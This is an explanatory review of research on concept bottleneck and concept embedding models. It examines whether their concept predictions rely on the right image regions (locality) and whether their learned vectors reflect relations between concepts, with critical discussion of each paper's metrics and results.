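# Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and coauthors on relations between concepts and locality in concept-based models

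## What are concept-based models, and what do their explanations assume?

A concept-based model is a neural network that explains its predictions through *concepts*, which are attributes a person can name, such as "white tail". The numbers an ordinary image classifier computes between the pixels and its prediction have no agreed meaning. A concept-based model ties some of these numbers to concepts that annotators have marked as present (1) or absent (0) in each training image. If the model labels a picture "apple", it can also output the concepts it detected, such as "red colour" and "round shape", and a user can check them against the picture.

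Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of researchers tested two assumptions behind such explanations. Naveen Raman of Carnegie Mellon University is first author of both main papers, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga is second, and Mateja Jamnik of the University of Cambridge is last. The work began with a 2023 workshop paper, written with Juyeon Heo of Cambridge, on whether a model predicts each concept from the part of the image that shows it. That paper grew into *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published in June 2025. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) examines whether a model's internal representations record how concepts are related. The three presented it at the machine learning conference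 ICML that year.

Espinosa Zarlenga grew up in Ecuador, studied at Cornell and began a doctorate at Cambridge in 2021. According to a profile by the scholarship programme Gates Cambridge, he aimed to design systems that explain their decisions in concepts users find intuitive. Trinity College Oxford now lists him as a Junior Research Fellow in Computer Science. He and Pietro Barbiero were joint first authors of the 2022 paper that introduced concept embedding models. Jamnik was a coauthor, so the group was partly testing models that its own members had introduced.

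### From a photograph to a species

The basic design is the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived and adapted to modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). If the input, $x$, is a photograph of a bird, a *concept predictor*, $g$, turns its pixels into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as 0.9 for "white tail" and 0.2 for "black wing". A *label predictor*, $f$, uses only those numbers to compute a probability for each species. The whole model is $f(g(x))$.

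The label predictor is usually simple. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to identify bird species, so a user can see how much each concept counts towards each species and trace a wrong species back to a wrong concept. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. Their best version misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and got about 3% of the concept values wrong.

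There are three ways to train the two stages. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the annotations and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true annotations. In *sequential* training, $f$ learns from the outputs of the trained $g$ instead. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise a weighted sum of concept errors and label errors. Joint training gave the 19.9%, but it also lets label errors change $g$.

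A person can also correct the model's concept values while using it, which is called a *concept intervention*. Suppose the tail in the photograph is plainly white but the model gave "white tail" only 0.1. The person sets the value to 1, and $f$ computes the species again. For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in groups, because concepts such as "red wing" and "black wing" describe the same property. They took the corrections from stored annotations instead of recruiting a person to make them. On knee X-rays, graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

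### Concepts as vectors

One number per concept is a narrow channel. If the annotated concepts leave out something that separates two species, a strict CBM has no proper way of passing it on, and accuracy suffers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the channel by giving each concept a vector. For each concept, a *concept embedding model* (CEM) computes two vectors from the image: $v_{\text{present}}$, which stands for the concept being present, and $v_{\text{absent}}$, which stands for its absence. A scoring function estimates from both the probability $p$ that the concept is present, and the model then mixes them into a single vector $v$:

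$$v = p \cdot v_{\text{present}} + (1-p) \cdot v_{\text{absent}}$$

The label predictor receives all the mixed vectors side by side, and the user still sees the probabilities. An intervention now replaces a concept's mixed vector. If the model gave "white tail" a probability of 0.1, the mixture is nine-tenths the "absent" vector, and correcting the probability to 1 replaces it with the "present" vector alone. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

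*Concept activation vectors* come from a different tradition, which analyses networks after training. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) works on any trained image classifier, even one built without a bottleneck and trained without concept labels. To find "striped", an analyst feeds striped images and random images through the network and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the score for "zebra" is the fraction of zebra images for which a small nudge to the activations along this vector raises the zebra output.

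Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts with consistent scores. TCAV has no equivalent of a CBM's interventions. Koh and colleagues point out that even if we find a direction that predicts a concept well, we still don't know how to change that concept alone.

### Two assumptions

A user who reads "white tail: 0.9" assumes that the number comes from the tail. The group calls the underlying property *locality*. A concept's *local region* in an image is the smallest set of input features, here pixels, that is enough to predict the concept's value fully. For "white tail", that is roughly the pixels of the tail. A model respects locality if nothing outside the region changes its prediction of the concept. Some concepts, such as the overall brightness of a photograph, have the whole image as their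 local region. Every model respects locality for those concepts, so testing them would be uninformative, and the group excluded them.

If locality fails, the explanation names something other than what the model relied on. For example, a model might infer a white tail from the shape of the head because the two nearly always appear together in its training photographs. Its explanation would then cite the white tail as a reason for identifying the species, although the tail played no part. Nobody will notice this on ordinary birds, but if a bird has the usual head and a dark tail, the model may still report a white one, and a user who trusts the report will misjudge both the bird and the model. Raman and colleagues give the example of a "red fruit" prediction that depends on the presence of a fruit bowl.

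Accuracy on held-out images may not reveal this, since those images usually contain the same coincidences as the training set. Koh and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation data are skewed. Using every available clue can make a predictor more accurate, but Raman and colleagues object that it changes what a concept's score means. If the model computes the "white tail" score from the head alone, the user can no longer learn anything about the tail from it.

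The other assumption is that a model represents related concepts as related. CEMs and TCAV both yield a vector for each concept, and it is natural to read closeness between vectors as closeness in meaning. In the ICML paper, Raman and colleagues expect "yellow head" to lie nearer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail", and treat this as a sanity check on whether a model has learned known patterns. Kim and colleagues had also called it natural for the vectors for "brown hair" and "black hair" to be far from perpendicular.

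This requirement is the weaker of the two. An explanation of a single prediction can be sound even if the vectors' geometry is disordered, and a plain CBM, with one number per concept, has no such geometry. Disordered geometry does harm any use that compares concepts, such as filling in an unknown concept from its neighbours.

### The images

Testing either assumption takes images with labelled concepts. The group used five existing collections, and only the bird photographs appear in both papers.

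| Dataset | What the images show | Concepts | Tested for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds of 200 species | 112 attributes of colour, shape and the like, in 28 groups | Locality and relations |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | Presence of 10 kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons | Locality |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 13 findings taken from medical notes | Relations |
| Coloured MNIST | Handwritten digits in colour | 10 digits and 10 colours | Relations |
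| dSprites | Simple computer-drawn shapes | Shape, location, size and orientation | Relations |

Coloured MNIST is the easy case because each digit always has its own colour and the correct pairs are known exactly. In dSprites, the concepts are only weakly correlated, so there is little structure to find.

The way CUB's concept labels were prepared affects everything measured with it. The annotations for its 11,788 photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled "black wings", every crow gets that label. The species therefore determines the concept labels. A predictor that recognised the species from the beak alone could get "white tail" right every time, and training on these labels would not push it to look at the tail.

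### Concept leakage

Concept leakage, another well-known defect of these models, is easy to confuse with a failure of locality. It means that a concept's predicted value or vector carries information beyond the concept itself, for example about the label or about other concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits. They trained a concept predictor for two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values couldn't help with the task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

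This happens because the outputs are probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher value for "is 4" than one that looks nothing like it, and those small differences reveal a good deal about which digit it is. The leakage occurred even though the concept predictor had never been trained on the odd-or-even task. Joint training further encourages leakage because it rewards the concept predictor for encoding label information in its outputs. Leakage is also hard to spot in use because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, even accurate concepts can leak, and performance does not directly suffer.

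Leakage concerns what a concept's output passes on to the label predictor, while locality concerns which parts of the input affect that output. A model can leak while respecting locality. For example, a concept predictor might use only the tail's pixels but let its value for "white tail" vary between 0.8 and 0.95 with the tail's shape, which hints at the species. A model can also violate locality without leaking, as it would if it inferred the tail's colour from the head and output a correct 0 or 1. Raman and colleagues insist on distinguishing leakage from locality largely for this reason.

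Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) has since come to defend some leakage, arguing in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an accurate model must get information from elsewhere when the annotated concepts do not contain everything the task requires. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy against 47.6% for a non-leaky one, predicted the concepts almost as well and still responded to interventions. The leaky model's training included a term that penalised label errors made after all concepts had been corrected; without such a term, several leaky models stopped responding to corrections. The evidence that leakage can be benign comes from concept accuracy, interventions and the label predictor's weights. None of these measures which pixels a concept came from, so the question of locality remains open.

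### An early warning

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), a Cambridge group that included Jamnik, were the first to examine that question directly. They ran two kinds of check in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

One experiment tested for leakage on the knee X-rays. The researchers trained CBMs with a single concept each and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had much lower errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single concept's true value could not have supplied that much information. Independently trained models had errors close to the oracle's.

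They drew *saliency maps* for the birds, which mark how strongly each pixel influences an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", three mapping methods missed the leg. Independent training had done well on the X-rays, but here its maps were as diffuse as those of joint training. They conclude in the abstract that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space".

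A handful of saliency maps cannot establish that. The researchers who produced them suspected that existing saliency methods might be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, and Kim and colleagues had already cited evidence that a network with randomised weights can produce maps much like those of a trained one. The maps also came from training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly, and the paper does not report how often the maps missed the concept's region. Raman and colleagues tested the models more directly by changing the pixels outside a concept's region, or blacking out the region itself, and measuring how much the prediction changed.

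## Do learned representations show which concepts are related?

Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. In the ICML paper, Raman and colleagues tested whether a model's vectors for such related concepts lie close together. They use the term *concept basis* for the set of vectors a method produces, one per concept.

### Comparing neighbours

Two separately trained networks have different internal axes, so comparing their vectors directly would be meaningless. The group compares neighbours instead. For each concept, they list the $t$ concepts whose vectors lie nearest to it and count how many appear on both bases' lists. With $k$ concepts, the distance between bases $B$ and $B'$ is

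$$\delta_b(B,B') = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|N_B(j)\cap N_{B'}(j)|}{t}$$

where $N_B(j)$ is the set of the $t$ nearest neighbours of concept $j$ in $B$.

Suppose $t = 3$, the group's usual choice, and the neighbours of "grey tail" are "grey wings", "grey back" and "white belly" in one basis, and "grey wings", "grey back" and "hooked beak" in the other. Two of the three match, so the overlap for this concept is 2/3. If half of all concepts have this overlap and the other half have none, the average overlap is 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. The measure uses only each concept's nearest few neighbours, so it cannot show that two concepts exclude each other, as "black wings" and "white wings" usually do.

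The group derives four scores from this distance. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

- *Stability* is the average overlap, $1-\delta_b$, between bases that one method learns in training runs with different random seeds.
- *Robustness* is the overlap between a basis learned from the original data and one learned after slight damage. The group flipped 1% of the concept labels and added noise to the pixels.
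- *Responsiveness* is the distance $\delta_b$ itself after severe damage, with random pixels and coin-flip labels. A method that finds the same relations in noise did not get them from the data.
- *Faithfulness* is the overlap with a reference basis that records how each concept bears on the label.

For the reference basis, the group trained a separate image network, so as not to favour any method under test. If $P_l(x)$ is the probability that this network gives to label $l$ for image $x$, the entry for concept $j$ and label $l$ is

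$$s_l^{(j)} = \sum_{x \text{ with } j} P_l(x) \; - \sum_{x \text{ without } j} P_l(x)$$

"White body" and "white head" should be neighbours if both make "pigeon" more likely. The score therefore measures agreement with the separate network's predictions. In explainability research, "faithfulness" more often means agreement with the reasoning of the model being explained.

The paper compares four bases. The TCAV basis consists of concept activation vectors from a trained classifier. A CEM computes a new vector for every image, so the CEM basis averages each concept's vectors over all training images that have the concept. Concept2Vec adapts word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from which words appear together. Concept2Vec learns to tell whether two concepts come from the same image, without using any pixels.

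In the *label basis*, a concept's vector is its list of annotations, one 0 or 1 per training image, and nothing is learned. Concepts that occur in the same images therefore get similar vectors. Raman and colleagues treat this basis as the ground truth and as an upper bound for the others. They also use it to fill in unknown concepts.

### The scores

On coloured MNIST, every digit has its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "digit 2" should be "colour 2". TCAV, Concept2Vec and the label basis found the right partner for every concept. The CEM found it for 87% ± 19% of concepts. Random guessing would find it about 5% of the time, so the CEM had clearly captured most of the pairs. The spread is very wide, and could come from three runs scoring 100%, 100% and 60%, for example.

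The scores on the bird photographs were much lower. For two unrelated bases, the expected overlap is $t/(k-1)$, because each of a concept's $t$ neighbours in one basis has that probability of being among its $t$ neighbours in the other. CUB has 112 concepts, so its expected overlap is 3/111, or about 0.027. CheXpert has only 13, so its expected overlap is 3/12, or 0.25. The paper does not state the number of concepts for dSprites.

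| Basis | CUB: faithfulness | CUB: stability | CheXpert: faithfulness | CheXpert: stability | dSprites: faithfulness | dSprites: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| CEM | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Label | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chance | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

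On CUB, two CEMs that differ only in their random seed give a concept the same neighbours no more often than expected by chance. Their faithfulness is 0.06, about twice the chance level, which means that roughly 20 of 336 neighbours (three for each of 112 concepts) match the reference, compared with nine by chance. Robustness was 0.02 for the CEM and 0.00 for TCAV, against 0.97 for the label basis. When the group drew the bases as cluster trees, the label basis and Concept2Vec grouped concepts with similar meanings, while the CEM and TCAV bases showed no visible order.

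Scores are higher on the CheXpert chest X-rays, but much of the improvement comes from having fewer concepts to choose from. TCAV's stability of 0.26 is again at chance. Its faithfulness of 0.47 is well above chance and close to the label basis's 0.52. However, the label basis is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with nearly three quarters on CUB. CheXpert therefore gives little reason to call the learned bases much worse than the label basis.

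The ranking only partly holds on dSprites. The CEM and TCAV were fairly stable, and TCAV had the highest robustness, at 0.40. The label basis scored only 0.19, so it is not an upper bound there, probably because the concepts are only weakly correlated. When no concept is clearly related to any other, flipping 1% of the labels is enough to change which concepts come out nearest.

Responsiveness hardly distinguishes the methods. A method with random neighbours will pass this test, because its neighbours change whenever anything changes. On CUB, unrelated bases would score about 0.97, and all four methods scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

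### What a low score means

Raman and colleagues conclude that popular concept-based models "fail to capture" known relations between concepts. The CUB scores show that these relations can't be reliably inferred from the positions of these vectors, but they don't establish whether the models have failed to learn the relations.

Part of the gap to the label basis comes from how the comparison is set up. The label basis has no random seed, so its stability is always 1.00. It also has an advantage in faithfulness. In the formula for $s_l^{(j)}$, the sum over images without the concept equals the sum over all images minus the sum over images with it. The total over all images is the same for every concept, so it cancels in the difference between two concepts' vectors. That difference then depends on how much probability each species receives across the images that have each concept. On CUB, the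 species determines the annotations, so the label basis records almost the same information, namely which species have the concept. Its faithfulness score of 0.73 is therefore partly a comparison of the annotations with themselves.

Concept2Vec is a fairer comparison because it has to learn its vectors. Even with direct access to the annotations, it reached a stability of only 0.29 on CUB. Finding the same three neighbours out of 111 candidates is hard when many concepts are almost equally close. The CEM and TCAV still score far below Concept2Vec.

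The design of CEMs offers an explanation. In the 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each concept its own pair of layers for computing its two vectors. All concepts share the weights of the scoring function, which gives their "present" vectors something in common whether or not the concepts are related. The training objective adds up label errors and concept errors, and no term compares the vectors of different concepts. The label predictor has separate weights for each concept's vector, so it can combine "grey wings" with "grey tail" wherever the two vectors lie, and training does not reward a CEM for placing them close together.

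This explanation does not apply to TCAV, whose vectors all lie in the same layer of one network and can properly be compared. The procedure may be at fault instead, because Raman and colleagues computed the vectors by comparison with only three randomly chosen reference concepts, while Kim and colleagues typically used 500 repetitions.

Other experiments suggest that CEMs hold more information about relations than their average vectors show. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on 28 of the CUB concepts, then fitted linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from the models' vectors. The classifiers were 94.33% accurate, but always answering "absent" would be right about three quarters of the time or more, because the 112 concepts form 28 groups whose members exclude one another. The vectors did contain information about the other concepts, though vectors that merely encoded the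 species could also support such predictions.

An appendix to the ICML paper contains similar evidence. Raman and colleagues trained CEMs on versions of coloured MNIST in which digit and colour matched in 0% to 100% of the images. As the match rate rose, the models predicted both concepts and labels more accurately and responded better to interventions. The group attributes this to a model's ability to infer the digit from the colour, and writes that CEMs "can capture inter-concept relationships", which seems to conflict with the paper's main conclusion.

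The two findings are compatible if the models use a relation without storing it as closeness between vectors. The network can learn to predict the digit directly from the coloured pixels, so the "digit 2" vector need not resemble the "colour 2" vector. Predicting the digit this way would also be a failure of locality.

### When a relation counts as leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) see a danger in a model recording relations between concepts, which has so far counted as a strength. If the value for "grey tail" also carries information about the wings, they call this *interconcept leakage*, a form of concept leakage. They grant that it may help a model by giving it a second route to the right label when it predicts a concept badly, but they count it against interpretability.

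Their measure uses mutual information, $I$, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, $H$, which is the uncertainty in a single quantity. Dividing the mutual information of two quantities $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of their entropies puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

For concepts $i$ and $j$ with annotations $c$ and predicted values $\hat{c}$, the interconcept leakage (ICL) score is

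$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - r(c_i,c_j)\bigr)$$

The term $r(c_i,c_j)$ is the relation already present in the annotations, and only what the predictions share beyond it counts as leakage. If the annotations for wings and tail share 0.3 on this scale and the predictions share 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. If the predictions also share 0.3, the leakage is zero.

The disagreement with the ICML paper is therefore fairly narrow. A model that reproduces the annotated relations exactly would satisfy both groups, and Parisini and colleagues even suggest training concept predictors to learn those relations as a way to reduce leakage. The two groups disagree about a model that has lost the relations altogether. The ICML paper would count this as a failure, but the model's leakage would be zero, the best possible score.

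In ordinary CBMs, interconcept leakage tends to go with a poorer response to interventions. Parisini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of leakage, corrected every concept, and measured how far each model's accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. On CUB, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.67 with interconcept leakage and 0.72 with leakage of information about the label, which the researchers regard as the more important of the two.

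They could not apply the formula to the vectors in CEMs, because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, and subtracting the annotations' value would have introduced a bias. Instead, they measured how much each concept's vector reveals about the annotations of the other concepts. Giving concept errors more weight in training, or correcting concepts more often during it, made the vectors more informative about their own concepts and, to a similar degree, about the others. Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, but in CEMs it reduced leakage only in the probabilities that the user sees, while the vectors that feed the label predictor held more information about other concepts.

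Some of this growth may be harmless, but there is no baseline to show how much. If grey wings and grey tails tend to occur together in the data, a vector that becomes better at encoding the wings must also become better at predicting the tail. Under the researchers' definition, that improvement is not leakage. This objection is weaker for two of their datasets of computer-drawn images, where they made the concepts uncorrelated.

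This result and the ICML paper's can both be true, because the two groups analysed CEM vectors differently. Parisini and colleagues, who found too much information about other concepts in the vectors, examined how a concept's vector varies from image to image. The vector for "grey tail", for example, might shift slightly whenever the wings are grey too. Raman and colleagues, who found no trace of relations, averaged over all images with a grey tail, which removes that variation.

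Espinosa Zarlenga also defines interconcept leakage as an excess over the annotations, where a concept's representation holds more information about other concepts than its annotations do, but accepts some of this excess. The 2026 defence of leakage requires a concept's own contribution to predicting the label to be in the part of its representation that an intervention changes. The rest of the representation may then hold additional information.

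### Checking the scores against an older measure

To support their four scores, Raman and colleagues compared them with the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), an earlier measure of leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Jamnik and others had introduced it in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). For every pair of concepts, one trains a small network to predict concept $j$ from the model's representation of concept $i$, and another to predict it from the true value of $i$. The results go into two tables, $\pi(\hat{c},c)$ and $\pi(c,c)$, and the score measures the overall difference between them:

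$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c) \rVert_F$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Squaring makes a shortfall count as much as an excess, so the OIS, unlike the ICL score, also penalises a model for losing a relation that the annotations contain.

The main text of the ICML paper links better values on each of the four scores to lower leakage. The appendix reports this comparison only for robustness in the CEM and the label basis. On most of the datasets, the more robust of the two, usually the label basis, also had the lower OIS. That result was nearly guaranteed because the label basis represents a concept in an image by its annotation, which the OIS also uses as its standard. The two tables that the OIS compares are therefore identical apart from chance variation in the small networks.

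Parisini and colleagues add that the OIS is unreliable. It was clearly non-zero even for CBMs that could not leak because the researchers had trained the two stages independently and passed only 0s and 1s between them. It also varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. It predicted the response to interventions less well than their label leakage score on all eight datasets, and less well than the ICL score on five. Researchers still use it, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). In the locality paper, Raman and colleagues found that it did not distinguish models with high locality leakage from models with low leakage, since it compares a model's outputs with the annotations regardless of which pixels the outputs came from.

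## Do concept predictors look at the right part of the image?

To test locality by altering images, Raman and colleagues first had to decide which pixels each concept may depend on. For an image $x$ with $m$ features, the local region of concept $j$, written $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, is a minimal subset of $\{1,\dots,m\}$ that fully predicts the concept's value. It varies from image to image, since a bird's tail, for example, is not always in the same place. In practice, nobody computes this minimal set, so the group used the fixed position of each shape in their own drawings, the boxes annotators had drawn around objects in COCO, and an area around the marked centre of each body part in CUB.

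On CUB, that area can differ from a local region as formally defined. If every bird of a species has the same labels, a distinctive head is enough to predict "white tail" fully, so the head would qualify as a local region for the tail's colour. The bird tests measure whether a prediction depends on the body part in the concept's name, which is therefore slightly different from the formal definition.

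### Changing everything outside the region

*Locality leakage* is the largest change in a concept's prediction that someone could cause without touching its local region, averaged over the $k$ concepts:

$$h_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x' \,:\, x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a \in \mathcal{L}_j(x)} \bigl|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\bigr|$$

Here $x'$ is an altered image that matches $x$ inside the region. If some change to the rest of the photograph lowers the value of "white tail" from 0.9 to 0.2, the leakage for that concept is 0.7. A perfectly local model scores 0.

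The group searched for the worst $x'$ with *projected gradient descent*. The algorithm computes how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the concept's value, moves the pixels a small step in the most damaging direction, resets those inside the region to their original values, and repeats. It may miss the worst image, so the measured leakage is a lower bound.

They ran this test on synthetic images with one, two, four or eight fixed positions, each holding a triangle or a square. Every position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent, so using one shape doesn't help a network predict another, which rules out the usual explanation for shortcuts.

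The concept predictors were convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and all reached perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels. But every network had a locality leakage of at least 0.4, and every seven-layer network had a leakage above 0.9. Deeper networks usually have more parameters and a larger *receptive field*, the area of the image that can influence a single unit. The group held the number of parameters and the receptive field constant in turn, and the seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0.

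Depth had a different effect in fully connected networks, where every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer. Adding layers generally reduced leakage, while widening a single layer from 5 to 15 units raised it from 0.63 to 0.97. These results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.40, so neither trend is certain. The oracle impurity score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for convolutional networks of every depth, although their leakage differed widely.

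Changes to the training procedure did not solve the problem:

- *Stopping early* lowered leakage only at the cost of accuracy. Networks that trained for 30 or more of the 50 rounds had perfect concept accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9.
- *Weight decay*, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, brought leakage down to 0.5 at its strongest setting, but accuracy fell too.
- *Adversarial training*, which adds a penalty for errors on deliberately altered images, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

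One objection is that no camera would produce these altered images, since the formula allows $x'$ to take any values outside the region. In an appendix, Raman and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the original image. Leakage fell as the penalty grew, but they still found lightly altered images with a leakage near 1. This answers part of the objection. But a penalty does not set a fixed limit on the change, so the experiment does not measure how much leakage a change of a given size can cause.

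High locality leakage proves that pixels outside a concept's region can change the concept's predicted value, but not that they do so on ordinary images. Adversarial changes can fool ordinary image classifiers too, and training on normal images does little to prevent it. The group's masking test comes closer to showing whether outside pixels affect predictions on ordinary images.

### Covering the part itself

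For this test, the group replaces a region with a constant colour, usually black. Let $M_j(x)$ be the image with the region of concept $j$ covered, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap with that of $j$. The effects of relevant and irrelevant masking are

$$h_{rm} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|g(M_j(x))_j - g(x)_j\bigr|$$

$$h_{im} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j'\in S_j}\bigl|g(M_{j'}(x))_j - g(x)_j\bigr|$$

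The first is the change in the "white tail" prediction when a black patch covers the tail, and the second is the change when the patch covers another part, such as the beak. If a model respects locality, the first should be high and the second near zero.

On the synthetic images, the seven-layer CBM scored 0.500 for relevant masking and 0.052 for irrelevant masking. An ideal model would also score 0.500 for relevant masking if triangles and squares are equally common. With the shape hidden, it can only return some fixed value $q$, which differs from its earlier answer by $1-q$ half of the time and by $q$ the other half, for an average of 0.5. So this network relied almost entirely on the relevant part of the image, even though its locality leakage was 1.000. The result needs some caution because, according to the caption of the table that reports it, the group did not run the masking test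 on synthetic images.

Concept predictors did worse on photographs. On COCO, covering an object changed its concept's predicted value by 0.144 on average, while covering an unrelated object changed it by 0.095. On CUB, the two figures were 0.113 and 0.107. Covering a bird's belly affected predictions about its back roughly as much as predictions about its belly. It made no difference whether the mask was black or the average colour of the training images.

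Raman and colleagues also treat it as a bad sign that masking the relevant part changes predictions so little. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between masks, because the average includes absent concepts, and covering a brown bird's tail should leave the prediction for "red tail" near zero. A local predictor should ignore the irrelevant mask, but on CUB that mask mattered almost as much as the relevant one. Some of its effect may come from black patches being unusual in photographs, but a predictor that depended on the named part would still have reacted more strongly when that part was covered.

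The clearest evidence that concept predictors can look at the wrong part of the image comes from birds' tails. Espinosa Zarlenga and coauthors covered tails with discs of increasing size, up to a radius of 30% of the image's width, and looked only at tail predictions that had at least 75% confidence beforehand. If these predictions had depended on the tail, confidence should have dropped towards 50%. Even the largest discs, which badly distorted the image, hardly changed the predictions. The group concludes that the models infer a tail's colour from the bird's body or head.

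### Do newer models do better?

Raman and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer smaller models and models with "greater representational capacity", such as CEMs and *probabilistic CBMs* (ProbCBMs), which represent each concept as a normal distribution over vectors. On CUB, they also tested a *label-free CBM*, which gets its concepts from a language model instead of annotators.

| Images | Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
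|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | not measured | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | not measured | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | not measured | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | not measured | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | not measured | 0.024 | 0.020 |
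| COCO | ProbCBM | not measured | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The case for CEMs and ProbCBMs rests mainly on their reduced leakage on synthetic images, but on those images they did much worse than the plain CBM in the masking test. Covering an unrelated shape changed their predictions by about a third, almost as much as covering the right one. On CUB, their predictions barely changed whichever part was covered, though they should change when the mask hides what the concept describes.

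The paper also says that ProbCBM has a larger gap between the masks on COCO, but this is true only of the ratio (0.024 is three times 0.008). The difference is 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the plain CBM. These results give no good reason to choose a CEM or a ProbCBM for locality.

The advice to use smaller models is not much better supported. It comes from an experiment that measured leakage in convolutional networks of different depths on images of triangles and squares. The group did not repeat the experiment on photographs because small networks could not learn CUB or COCO.

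### How much is the fault of the labels?

The CUB models may have learned to match their training labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that giving every bird of a species the same concept labels is wrong for some birds, because appearance can vary with sex and age, and a part may be out of sight. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but they used this only for interventions, not in training. If a branch hides the tail, the photograph can still be labelled "white tail", and a network can predict that label correctly only by using something other than the tail.

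Raman and colleagues suggest hidden tails as a possible cause. They use the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues selected. These attributes normally come with species-wide labels, but Raman and colleagues do not say which labels they trained on.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used playing cards to show that better labels can produce better behaviour. Each image contains three cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the poker hand. Every labelled card is visible. They used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit for it among the pixels, and measured the share of positive credit that fell on the right card. An even spread over the three cards would give 33%.

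With all 52 cards in varied combinations, the figure was 70% to 80% for most concepts. It was only 30% to 40% for a network with the same architecture but no concept labels, so the tracing method alone does not explain the higher figure.

The researchers then gave each type of hand one fixed set of three cards, as CUB gives each species one fixed set of attributes. The two and four of hearts now appeared only together, in the straight flush, so a network could detect either card by looking at the other. For most concepts, the network no longer relied on the right card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appeared in two different hands.

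This finding fits the masking result on the synthetic shapes. In both experiments, the labels were accurate, the concepts varied freely, and plain CBMs relied mostly on the right part of the image. The finding also limits how far the CUB result generalises.

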